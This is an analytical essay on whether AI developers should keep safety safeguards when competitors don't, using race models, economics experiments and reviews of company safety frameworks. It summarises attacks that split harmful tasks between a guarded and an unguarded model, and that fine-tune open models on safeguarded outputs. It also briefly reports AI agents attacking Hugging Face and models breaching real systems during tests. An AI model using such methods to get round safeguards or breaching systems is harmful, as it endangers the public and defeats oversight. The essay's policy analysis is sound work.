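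The harm a filter prevents depends on which attackers it stops as well as how many. If the 60 who switch include the best-organised groups, they might account for 90% of the expected harm, and the filter would prevent only 10%. But novices are the least likely to find and run an alternative, and they are a large part of what developers worry about. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

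Most evidence about switching comes from ordinary customers, and it is mixed. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey with a rather tech-savvy sample, 82.4% of respondents used at least two AI assistants. But *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, describes early adopters who build a model into their systems and then find it hard to replace. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data showing that closed models handled about 80% of the text processed on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, although open models were far cheaper and performed about 90% as well.

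Attackers probably switch more readily than these customers. A business can keep overpaying for a model that works, but an attacker blocked by a filter has to try something else. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that open-weight models modified to remove their tendency to refuse are available on public platforms. Catherine Flick, a professor of technology ethics quoted in the article, points out that their answers to dangerous questions may never have been tested for accuracy. That matters most to novices, who can't easily recognise a wrong answer.

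### Combining models

The condition about complementarities rests on an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), reported in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They split harmful tasks into a difficult but benign part, which they gave to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and an easy but harmful part, which they gave to a weaker model that rarely refuses.

In one test, researchers tried to get models to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw, using 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote the code without being told about the flaw, and Meta's Llama 2 70B then added it. Together they succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. Having a single model do both parts helped very little, so the improvement came from combining models, not just from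 splitting the task.

Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B, which was already fairly good at the task, went from 24% alone to 50% with Opus. In a test with hacking scripts, the weaker model made up harmless tasks that resembled the real one, the stronger model solved them, and the weaker model used the solutions as examples. The best pair succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 11% for the better of its two models alone. Success generally rose as either model became more capable.

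The models are old, the tasks were artificial, and another AI model, GPT-4, judged the results. Jones and colleagues also made little effort to trick the strong models into breaking their rules, though doing so might have worked better for some tasks. And they paired a guarded model with an unguarded one, but the condition concerns two unguarded models. The experiment shows that models can have complementary strengths, but it does not measure how much a second unguarded model would add.

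Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) later found a similar weakness in better-protected models. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, they asked safeguarded frontier models harmless questions from fields close to hazardous chemistry, then trained open models on the answers. This closed about 40% of the gap in harmful ability between the original open model and an unrestricted frontier model, and the attack worked better with more capable frontier models.

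Suppose the open model scores 20 on a test of harmful ability and the unrestricted frontier model scores 70. The attack would raise the open model's score to about 40. The filter fails to prevent this increase, but removing it would give attackers a model that scores 70 without any training. A careful developer's model can therefore make a careless developer's model more dangerous, which is a reason to improve the filter and watch for suspicious patterns of harmless questions rather than remove the filter.

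### How far the followers lag

Attackers who switch to an unguarded model get the same help only if it is equally capable. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models trail the leading closed American models by just over four months. Amodei estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months for Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. Both estimates are of general ability, and the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be shorter or longer.

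A four-month lag makes the leader's filter more valuable than the earlier example suggests. When the leader's model gains a new dangerous ability, attackers have no open-weight equivalent for about four months, and defenders can use that time to patch software or prepare in other ways. A leader that releases a better model every four months could stay ahead of open-weight models almost permanently. If a developer's models are four months behind the frontier, an open-weight equivalent is usually available from the start, so the developer's filter is worth much less.

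Testing is a better guide than reputation to whether two models are equivalent. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), researchers deliberately trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be harmful. The model improved, especially in biology, but on average it stayed below OpenAI's closed model o3. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add some new biological risk but would not significantly advance what the most capable models could do. They also warned that, if progress continued, even small open models could reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger.

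### Loss of control

In the simplest case, loss of control works like an accident. Williams and colleagues give the example of a risky model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. A second such model could double that chance. They add that several escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, which would make them harder to control than any one model.

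If this is right, a safeguard becomes more valuable as more competitors refuse it. Suppose each developer that drops its safeguard adds 0.8 points to the yearly risk, and each pair of unguarded models adds another 0.3. The second developer to drop its safeguard then adds 1.1 points, because its model forms a pair with the first. The third adds 1.4 points, because its model forms two new pairs, and the fifth adds 2.0.

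There is little evidence about how large this effect is. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July all came from OpenAI, so the attack does not show whether agents from competing companies would cooperate with, ignore or interfere with each other.

Compounding also has a limit, because if one escaped model is enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe, a second escape adds no further harm once the first has happened. The case for keeping a safeguard against loss of control is therefore strongest while total risk is still fairly low.

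### What race models add

The analysis so far has assumed that competitors behave the same way whatever the careful developer does. Economists and AI researchers have also built models of races in which competitors respond. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early example, describes several teams competing to build the first transformative AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' precautions don't affect this probability. The teams' "enmity" *e* measures how much they mind losing, from 0 if they don't care who succeeds to 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

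Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so the team gains *εes*/*µ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). With five teams and both *µ* and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. With two teams, the risk is 50%. With five teams and half as much enmity (*e* = 0.5), it is 60%.

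Suppose one of the five teams follows a stricter standard while the other four keep their safety level at 0.2. If it raises its safety to 0.4, its chance of winning falls from 20% to about 6.6%, and the total risk falls from 80% to 78.7%. If it raises its safety to 1, the total risk is almost exactly 80% again, because the team wins less than one race in 10,000. Compliance doesn't raise the total risk in this example, but extreme caution barely lowers it. This supports the objection that the least careful developers determine the total risk, and it also suggests that a moderate safeguard can reduce risk more than a very demanding one.

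A team with a lead can choose a higher level of safety. If all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 can choose a safety level of 0.3 without giving the second team a reason to cut corners and overtake it.

These results depend on the assumptions that one AI decides everything, that safety always slows development, and that each team chooses its safety level only once. Later models change some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that ignore safety are faster, but only they bear the risk of disaster. That fits a product recall, which mainly hurts the developer, better than an engineered pandemic, which would hurt many other people.

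*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go into speed. But UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, also reports that if one company can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, because they are under less pressure to keep pace. This is the opposite of the fear that rivals will speed up to take advantage of a careful company's slower pace.

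Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much rivals might slow down if one company does. In the main scenario, three companies each put 50% of their computing power into making models more capable, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. If one company cuts its share to 0.06%, which is close to stopping, its rivals cut theirs to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. If a common rule held all three to 0.06%, the risk would fall to 6%. One company acting alone therefore achieves about 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would.

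If the rivals had not slowed, the risk would be about 61% under Gan's equations. The rivals' response therefore adds only about 4 percentage points to the benefit. Most of the benefit comes from the danger the careful company no longer creates itself, so its restraint helps even if no rival slows.

The rivals could also respond by speeding up. For small changes, Gan finds that they slow down if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each company keeps if it survives without winning, where *N* is the number of companies, and speed up if the prize is smaller. The threshold is 3 for three companies and 15 for five, so rivals are more likely to speed up when there are more companies. The 75% comes from a scenario and is not an estimate of the actual danger. The companies in the model also choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't react as a lead grows or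 shrinks.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities exceed a safety level that rises steadily as research and institutions improve. The leader may therefore stop and wait until either safety or its competitor catches up, while a pause by the follower does not reduce the current risk.

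A pause by the leader helps more when its lead is larger. Suppose the leader is two months of full-speed development above the safety level, and the safety level rises at half that speed. If the leader stops, safety catches up in four months. A competitor six months behind can't overtake the leader in that time, so the pause removes the danger completely for a while. A competitor one month behind catches up with the leader after a month. Both are then still one and a half months above the safety level, and the competitor can push the risk back up.

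Fudenberg and Koh find that firms keep racing when the risk of disaster is low, that only restraint is stable when the risk is high, and that either is possible in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their unreleased models can do, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues had found that information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. In their example with five teams, making capabilities public raises the risk from 80% to 83%. But those teams could not react to anything they learned during the race. Real developers can, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide.

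People in a laboratory seem to respond to each other's choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps but increased their own risk of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had chosen it or when they were behind.

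A careful developer's example could therefore encourage a competitor to be careful too, but falling behind could tempt the careful developer to cut corners. This evidence is tentative because neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses was supported, and they found these patterns in a later analysis. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it.

### Whether users move to competitors

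A test of displacement came in June 2026, when Anthropic had to withdraw its two newest models. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company had widely released one of them, Fable 5, that same week. Anthropic's share of traffic on OpenRouter fell from 20.7% that week to 17.6% two weeks later. Over the same period, the share of GLM-5.2, a new Chinese open-weight model, rose from zero to 6.7%.

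The loss was smaller than these shares suggest. Total traffic on OpenRouter grew by about 10% over those two weeks, so the amount of text that Anthropic's models processed there fell by only about 6%. Some of that drop may have been due to GLM-5.2's release rather than the withdrawal. OpenRouter also makes switching unusually easy, so companies that have built Anthropic's models into their own systems may have moved less.

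Anthropic may have lost more users later because people didn't know how long they would have access to Fable. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, observed in July that OpenAI was winning users for this reason. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits the idea that customers tolerate a short interruption more easily than an unreliable supplier.

A developer that delays training its next model loses less at first than one that withdraws a model, because its customers keep what they already have. The losses come later, if competitors release something better. Waiting can also help a developer commercially. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes how the advantage of being first can lead firms to release AI too early, but also how firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experience.

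There is much less evidence about whether a delay moves research to competitors. A delay might even slow some of them. Kaunismaa and colleagues' attack worked better with more capable frontier models, and developers can also use a leader's answers to train ordinary abilities. If followers rely on those answers, a leader that delays a new model also delays what they can learn from it. This would not slow a competitor that does its own research.

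### Which risks favour which position

| Type of risk | What one developer's compliance achieves if others refuse | Position it favours most |
|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | Nearly as much as if all complied | Keeping the standard |
| Misuse, with no equally capable unguarded model | Nearly full protection until others catch up | Keeping the standard |
| Misuse, with an equally capable unguarded model that is easy to find and use | Little, and less with each further gap | Relaxing that filter, or enforcement against the source of the gap |
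| Loss of control, for safeguards that cost little speed | At least as much as for accidents, unless a competitor is already extremely dangerous | Keeping the standard |
| Loss of control, for a long pause | A lot with a large lead, much less with a small one | Conditional commitments and enforcement |

The case for relaxing is strongest in the third row, but even there enforcement could stop more attackers. In the example with 100 attackers, the careful developer's filter stops 40, and closing the competitor's gap would stop the other 60. If the unguarded model is open-weight, that gap can't be closed once the model is released.

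Many safeguards also protect against more than one type of risk. Monitoring can catch both a criminal misusing a model and a model behaving dangerously on its own. Suppose it lowers the yearly risk of a catastrophe from misuse by 0.5 percentage points and from accidents by 0.8 points. If a competitor's unguarded model wiped out the whole benefit against misuse, monitoring would still lower the risk by 0.8 points. A developer that compared only the two companies' filters would miss this and could switch off a system that still provided most of its original benefit.

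## Whether relaxing in response to non-compliance wears the standard down

When one of the four careful developers drops its safeguard, it adds about 0.8 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. The expected increase is larger if its decision makes the other three more likely to drop theirs. It is about 1.3 points if each of them then does so with a probability of 20%, and 2 points if the probability is 50%. Similarly, removing a filter that no longer stops anyone does no direct harm, but it could still be a mistake if competitors respond by weakening safeguards that do work.

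### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues describe two ways a standard could erode. One is a "race to the bottom", in which one developer drops a safeguard and the others quickly lower theirs to avoid falling behind. If every developer measures itself against its competitors, the least responsible one effectively sets the standard for all.

How far such a race goes depends on how many defectors each developer will tolerate before it joins them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this kind of chain reaction in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A small change in one developer's attitude can decide whether the standard collapses. Suppose one of five developers drops a safeguard regardless of what the others do, a second will drop it once one has, a third once two have, and so on. All five then drop it. If the second developer instead waits until two others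 have dropped it, nobody follows the first, and four developers keep the safeguard.

Under a clause like OpenAI's, a single careless release could allow every other developer with such a clause to relax its safeguards at the same time. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the careless competitor, but several developers could each do that and still end up only slightly above the lowest standard.

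A developer can also relax in response to another without deciding to. Meta's 2025 framework let the company weigh benefits against risks when deciding how to release a model below the critical threshold. If Meta released a fairly dangerous open-weight model on those grounds, Microsoft's next model would look less dangerous, because Microsoft compares its own models with the open-weight models already available.

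Williams and colleagues call the gradual form the "boiling frog", where many small increases in risk add up without anyone noticing. Suppose all five developers use the safeguard, so each has a 0.2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe and the total risk is 1.0%. They all treat a change as negligible if it adds less than 0.05 percentage points. Every quarter, each developer makes one change that adds 0.04 points, perhaps by testing a little less or letting a filter miss a few more requests.

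| Time since the first change | Yearly risk from each developer | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20% | 1.0% |
| 1 year | 0.36% | 1.8% |
| 5 years | 1.00% | 4.9% |

After a year, the total risk is as high as if one developer had abandoned the safeguard. After five years, it is as high as if nobody had ever used it, although all 100 changes passed the test. If each developer had instead kept the sum of its changes since the start within 0.1 points, it could have made only two changes, and the total risk would have stayed at about 1.4%.

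### Experiments on conditional cooperation

Laboratory experiments show that people readily contribute less when others do. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Students could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, which paid every member of the group 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver 0.6 tokens but earned the group 1.6. If all four gave everything, each ended up with 32 tokens, but a student who kept everything while the other three gave everything ended up with 44.

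The students first chose a fixed contribution. They then filled in a table of how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. To make the tables count, the experimenters picked one member of each group at random and used that person's table to set their contribution, based on the average of the others' fixed contributions.

About half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30% were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14% gave more as the others gave more, but only up to a point, after which they gave less. The rest followed no clear pattern. On average, the conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did.

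The experiment had no repeated rounds, but its results help explain why contributions usually fall when people play the game many times. Suppose a group has one free rider and three conditional cooperators, each of whom gives the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round. If the cooperators start by giving 18 tokens, they give 12 in the next round, then 8, then about 5, a fall of about 70% even though none of them set out to free ride.

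Fischbacher and Gächter tested this explanation in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments* (2010), in which 140 participants played ten rounds with changing partners. Contributions fell steadily, mainly because most people preferred to give a little less than they expected from others. Contributions can therefore fall even in a group with no outright free riders. If everyone gives 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall to 59% of their original level after five rounds. Developers that promise "comparable" safeguards could weaken them in the same way if each interprets the word slightly in its own favour.

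A different kind of game more closely resembles the sudden form of erosion. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil asked groups of 14 to 16 people to choose a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned more when the lowest number in the group was higher, so the best result was for all of them to choose 7, but anyone who chose a number above the lowest earned less than if they had matched it. Within a few rounds the lowest number had fallen to 1 in every group, and by the tenth round most participants were choosing 1. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7. A handful of frontier developers may therefore find it easier to maintain a high standard than a large industry would.

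Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000) supports enforcement as an alternative to relaxation. Participants could pay to reduce each other's earnings, and in groups that stayed together, contributions then rose towards the maximum instead of falling. Conditional cooperators had often cut their contributions because they had no other way to punish free riders.

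These experiments are a limited guide to what AI companies will do. The participants were mostly students playing anonymously for small sums, while a company answers to investors, customers, employees and courts. Companies also know their competitors and have reputations to protect, which makes them more likely to maintain a standard. But a manager who wants to cooperate may still relax the standard because of a duty to shareholders or a fear of losing the company's lead.

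The students also knew exactly how much the others had given, or could specify a response to every amount, but a developer often can't tell how good a competitor's safeguards are. It may relax its own safeguards because it wrongly believes a competitor has done so, or fail to notice when one has. The students in the group bore the whole loss from free riding, whereas most of the harm from weak AI safeguards would fall on the public. A developer therefore has an extra reason to keep its safeguards, which is to protect the public, but less financial incentive to do so than if it bore all the harm itself.

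### Three studies of compliance

If relaxation spreads among developers, it should show in their promises and actions. Three studies have scored companies on these, but they measured different things.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that the Biden administration secured from AI companies, mostly in 2023. They split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence in what each of 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

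The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because companies may have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and some of the eleven mostly do not develop their own models.

This study covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether compliance was rising or falling. It does show that weak compliance by some companies had not pulled the rest down to the same level. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. But this is only weak evidence against erosion. Many of the low scorers, such as Apple and Palantir, were not competing to build the most capable models, so frontier developers had little reason to match them.

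In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' written safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best provision from the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately demanding, and they measure only what the companies promise.

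A company's risk tolerance is the maximum risk it is willing to accept. If the company states it clearly, outsiders can see when a later version of its safety policy accepts more. All twelve companies assessed scored below 25% on defining their tolerances in terms that outsiders could check, which makes gradual erosion especially hard to notice.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so Stelling and colleagues could also compare versions. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised to let outside experts test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the August version, it said only that it "may" notify them, and it dropped the commitment to outside testing. Google DeepMind replaced a promise that it "will" update its safety arguments with a statement that it "may" do so if necessary, and removed the names of the internal bodies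 responsible for oversight. Neither company clearly explained these changes.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the three studies and reports a retreat most directly. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies, giving Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and failing xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

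The index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models. These are reasons to be cautious about the grades, but anyone can check most of the changes to the pledges by comparing the published texts.

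A fourth measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, rates how much companies disclose about their models, but its 2024 and 2025 scores are hard to compare. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between those years. The 2025 edition added new criteria and rated several companies for the first time, including xAI, which scored 14. The average could therefore have fallen even if no company disclosed less than before.

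### Cause or coincidence

The studies leave little doubt that several leading developers weakened their written commitments. Whether competitors caused this is much less clear.

| Date | Change | Likely or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a broad escape clause | A competitor might be careless in future |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind says its adoption of safeguards may depend on others | Some safeguards achieve little unless everyone uses them |
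| April 2025 | OpenAI adds an escape clause | A competitor might be careless in future |
| August 2025 | xAI softens its promises on outside testing | None clearly given, but it had just released a more capable model |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind softens several promises | None clearly given |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause commitment | Expected competition, ambiguous test results and little government action |
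| April 2026 | Meta replaces its framework and, according to the index, weakens its pause commitment | The index reports none |

The best evidence that anything spread between companies is that three leading ones adopted similar escape clauses within about six months. They may have copied one another, but companies that signed the Seoul commitments had also promised to publish frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025, so many were writing or revising their policies at the same time. The clauses only permit a company to relax its policy, and no company is known to have announced using one.

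xAI's own model is a more likely reason for the change to its framework than a competitor's conduct. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published the next month, omitted those thresholds. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them for this reason, but a company can be tempted to lower a standard because it is about to fail it.

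The reviewer's claim that Anthropic's retreat undermined everyone's frameworks needs qualifying. OpenAI's clause, which the Future of Life Institute counts as part of the retreat, came ten months before Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so the rewrite can't have caused it. Meta's new framework and the latest version of Google DeepMind's appeared about two months after the rewrite. The two companies may have been imitating Anthropic, or their policies may already have been in preparation. Neither the index nor the reporting on it contains evidence that either company was responding to Anthropic.

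Anthropic did name competition as a reason for its rewrite, but it was responding to what competitors might do if it paused. This is still a form of erosion, and perhaps a more worrying one than the race to the bottom, because it doesn't require anyone to defect. If each developer expects the others to relax their standards and relaxes its own first, all the standards can fall without anyone breaking them. This fits the experiments, since participants in the ten-round game adjusted their contributions to what they expected from others.

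Companies could also weaken their standards at the same time without influencing each other. They all faced a US government that had become less interested in regulation and found some of the promised safeguards harder to build than they had hoped.

### Safeguards that survived or became stronger

So far, companies have given up promises about the future more readily than safeguards they already use. Anthropic's rewritten policy kept its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons and, according to the index, commits the company to measures at least as strong against novel ones. This difference makes commercial sense because Anthropic has already built its filters and adjusted to their drawbacks, whereas keeping the promise to pause might have meant forgoing an entire generation of models. It also means there have been few tests of what happens when a safeguard in daily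 use becomes a serious competitive burden.

OpenAI tightened its standards about six months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also suspended many projects related to Astra or to hacking until they could meet a stricter security standard. Anthropic's retreat did not prevent these changes. But OpenAI was reacting to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might be critically dangerous, so the episode is better evidence of how companies respond to their own incidents than of how they respond to a careless competitor.

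Stricter conduct may also spread between developers. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. OpenAI's openness may have encouraged Anthropic's, or the attack may have prompted developers to check their records. Timing alone doesn't show that one disclosure led to the other, just as it doesn't show a race to the bottom.

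Google DeepMind deleted its line about depending on others' conduct in September 2025, which shows that a relaxation clause doesn't have to be permanent. However, the deletion is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the company's policy still depends on competitors in another way. Stelling and colleagues found that the same revision introduced a provision that lets the company justify a deployment partly by how little risk it adds relative to competitors.

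The strongest evidence against a general collapse is that voluntary frameworks became the basis of law. California already requires large developers to publish frameworks, which they could once have abandoned at will, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Companies that sign the European code must give the regulator a framework. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, even as some weakened their pledges to pause.

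Legislators can stop a standard from falling below a certain level, though companies can still weaken any promise that goes beyond it. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, which covers harms such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths. Its promise to pause was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with the most extreme risks, such as threats to humanity's survival. California's law had been in force for nearly eight weeks when Anthropic dropped that promise.

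### What would show that relaxation spreads

Better evidence would start with when developers weaken their commitments. Suppose each of five developers normally weakens a commitment in one quarter out of ten. One visibly drops a safeguard, and three of the other four weaken a commitment in the next quarter. If those four acted independently at their usual rate, at least three would do this in the same quarter only about 0.4% of the time, so coincidence would be a poor explanation.

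A shared cause could still be responsible, such as a sudden fall in investment that makes every company cut costs. To rule this out, researchers could compare different safeguards at the same companies. If a competitor drops its filter against hacking and the others then weaken their hacking filters but not their biological ones, financial pressure doesn't explain the pattern very well. The case that the companies were responding to the competitor would be stronger if its closest rivals relaxed the most, and if they restored their filters after the competitor restored its own.

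A race to the bottom would look much less likely if a major developer openly dropped an important safeguard and its closest competitors kept theirs for a year despite a real disadvantage. OpenAI may soon provide a smaller piece of evidence. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. The new version could keep, narrow or remove the competitor clause.

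Companies' own explanations would help as well. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to their frameworks. These explanations may be self-serving, but a company that cites a competitor's conduct at least gives outsiders a claim to check. The law does not require an explanation when a company applies its framework more loosely without changing the text.

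Detecting gradual erosion would take regular tests of the models themselves, using the same dangerous requests each time and comparing the results with those from a fixed starting date. Suppose a developer's filter stops 95% of such requests at first, and that share falls by one percentage point each quarter. No single drop would attract much attention, and each might be within the test's margin of error. After two years the filter would stop 87%, and the share getting through would have risen from 5% to 13%.

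## Whether a partly obeyed standard stays legitimate

A developer whose competitors keep weakening their filters may decide that the standard no longer binds anyone. That is a claim about the standard's legitimacy, which can be normative or sociological. A standard is legitimate in the normative sense if developers ought to follow it, and in the sociological sense if people believe they ought to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the sociological sense to Max Weber, who thought that such beliefs make social behaviour more stable than self-interest or habit can.

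Non-compliance can weaken a standard's justification without weakening people's belief in it, and the reverse can also happen. If all five developers secretly switch off a safeguard, the public still believes in the standard, but it has lost much of its justification because it no longer protects anyone. If only one developer drops the safeguard but the news makes the front pages, officials and employees elsewhere may conclude that the standard is a sham, even though the safeguard at each of the other four developers still removes about as much accident risk as before.

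The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a way to tell when a breach affects a standard's normative legitimacy. He argues that an authority is justified if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Suppose a developer releases a dangerous model 10% of the time when it relies on its own judgement, but only 4% of the time when it follows tests written by independent experts. A competitor's breach changes neither number, so the developer still has the same reason to follow the tests. A breach does weaken the reason to comply with a joint pause, because much of the reason for stopping is that the others will stop too.

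### How much obedience a rule needs

The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen argued in *The Dynamic Aspect of Law* that only another rule can make a rule legally binding, or "valid". A court's sentence is valid because a criminal law authorises it, and the criminal law is valid because the constitution gave the legislature the power to pass it. At the end of the chain, people presuppose that one ought to follow the constitution.

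Kelsen argues that rules need obedience to stay valid, even though obedience is not what makes them valid. He compares obedience to food, which a person needs to stay alive although eating and living are different things. If people stop following a constitution, for instance after a successful revolution, all the laws based on it lapse unless the new order adopts them.

This condition applies mainly to the legal order as a whole, which has to be effective only "by and large". A single law stays valid when some people break it. Kelsen thought that a rule nobody could break would be meaningless, since there is no point in commanding what will happen anyway. But a law that nobody obeys or applies can lapse, which lawyers call desuetude.

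Many drivers ignore speed limits, but Thomas Adams points out in *The Efficacy Condition* that this does not leave the motorway without rules. He also agrees with Kelsen that enforcement counts towards a law's effectiveness as well as obedience, so a widely broken law can remain in force if courts enforce it.

If half of the large developers in California ignored SB 53, it would still be valid law. It belongs to a legal order that Californians mostly obey, and the attorney general could still sue. A voluntary standard is not part of such an order. Adams contrasts law, which controls a whole population, with the rules of a club, which govern only its members. A club rule that most members ignore may exist only as text.

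It isn't always clear whether "most" means most developers or most of the activity a standard was written for. If four of five developers follow a voluntary standard but the fifth does 60% of all frontier training, the standard covers only 40% of that training.

A standard can also be in force in only part of its intended territory. Adams discusses Yap, an island group in Micronesia that the United States once administered, where the official legal code came entirely from American law. Most islanders knew little about the code and settled many disputes in traditional ways. The legal theorist Brian Tamanaha concluded that a legal system can exist without general obedience. Adams replies that the system existed only where it had control, mainly in government business and the capital. An international AI standard that American developers followed and Chinese developers ignored would similarly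 be in force only among the American developers.

Kelsen explains why a breach does not cancel a law, but not why anyone has a moral reason to obey it. He held that law can have any content, so a valid rule may be unjust or foolish.

### What free riders owe

One moral reason comes from the principle of fair play, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart formulated in 1955. It holds that people who restrict their freedom under common rules have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play* (Tosi, 2018) gives the example of a railway with no ticket barriers. A passenger who boards without paying wrongs the people who buy tickets, because the service exists thanks to them, even if the train has empty seats.

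John Rawls limited Hart's principle to just schemes whose benefits the person has accepted. He also assumed that such a scheme works only if nearly everyone cooperates. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, rejects this as a condition. He imagines a community that bans watering lawns in the evening to preserve water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half of the residents watered. The ban is inefficient, but a resident who ignores it still takes advantage of neighbours who obey it. On this view, a developer can't excuse itself by showing that the standard would work without its cooperation.

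A non-complier can benefit from other developers' restraint by using their published safety methods, or by attracting customers who trust AI because the careful companies have avoided disasters. If it then skips the safeguards, it is in much the same position as the passenger without a ticket. Tosi argues that only following the scheme's rules counts as a fair return, so funding some safety research instead would not be enough.

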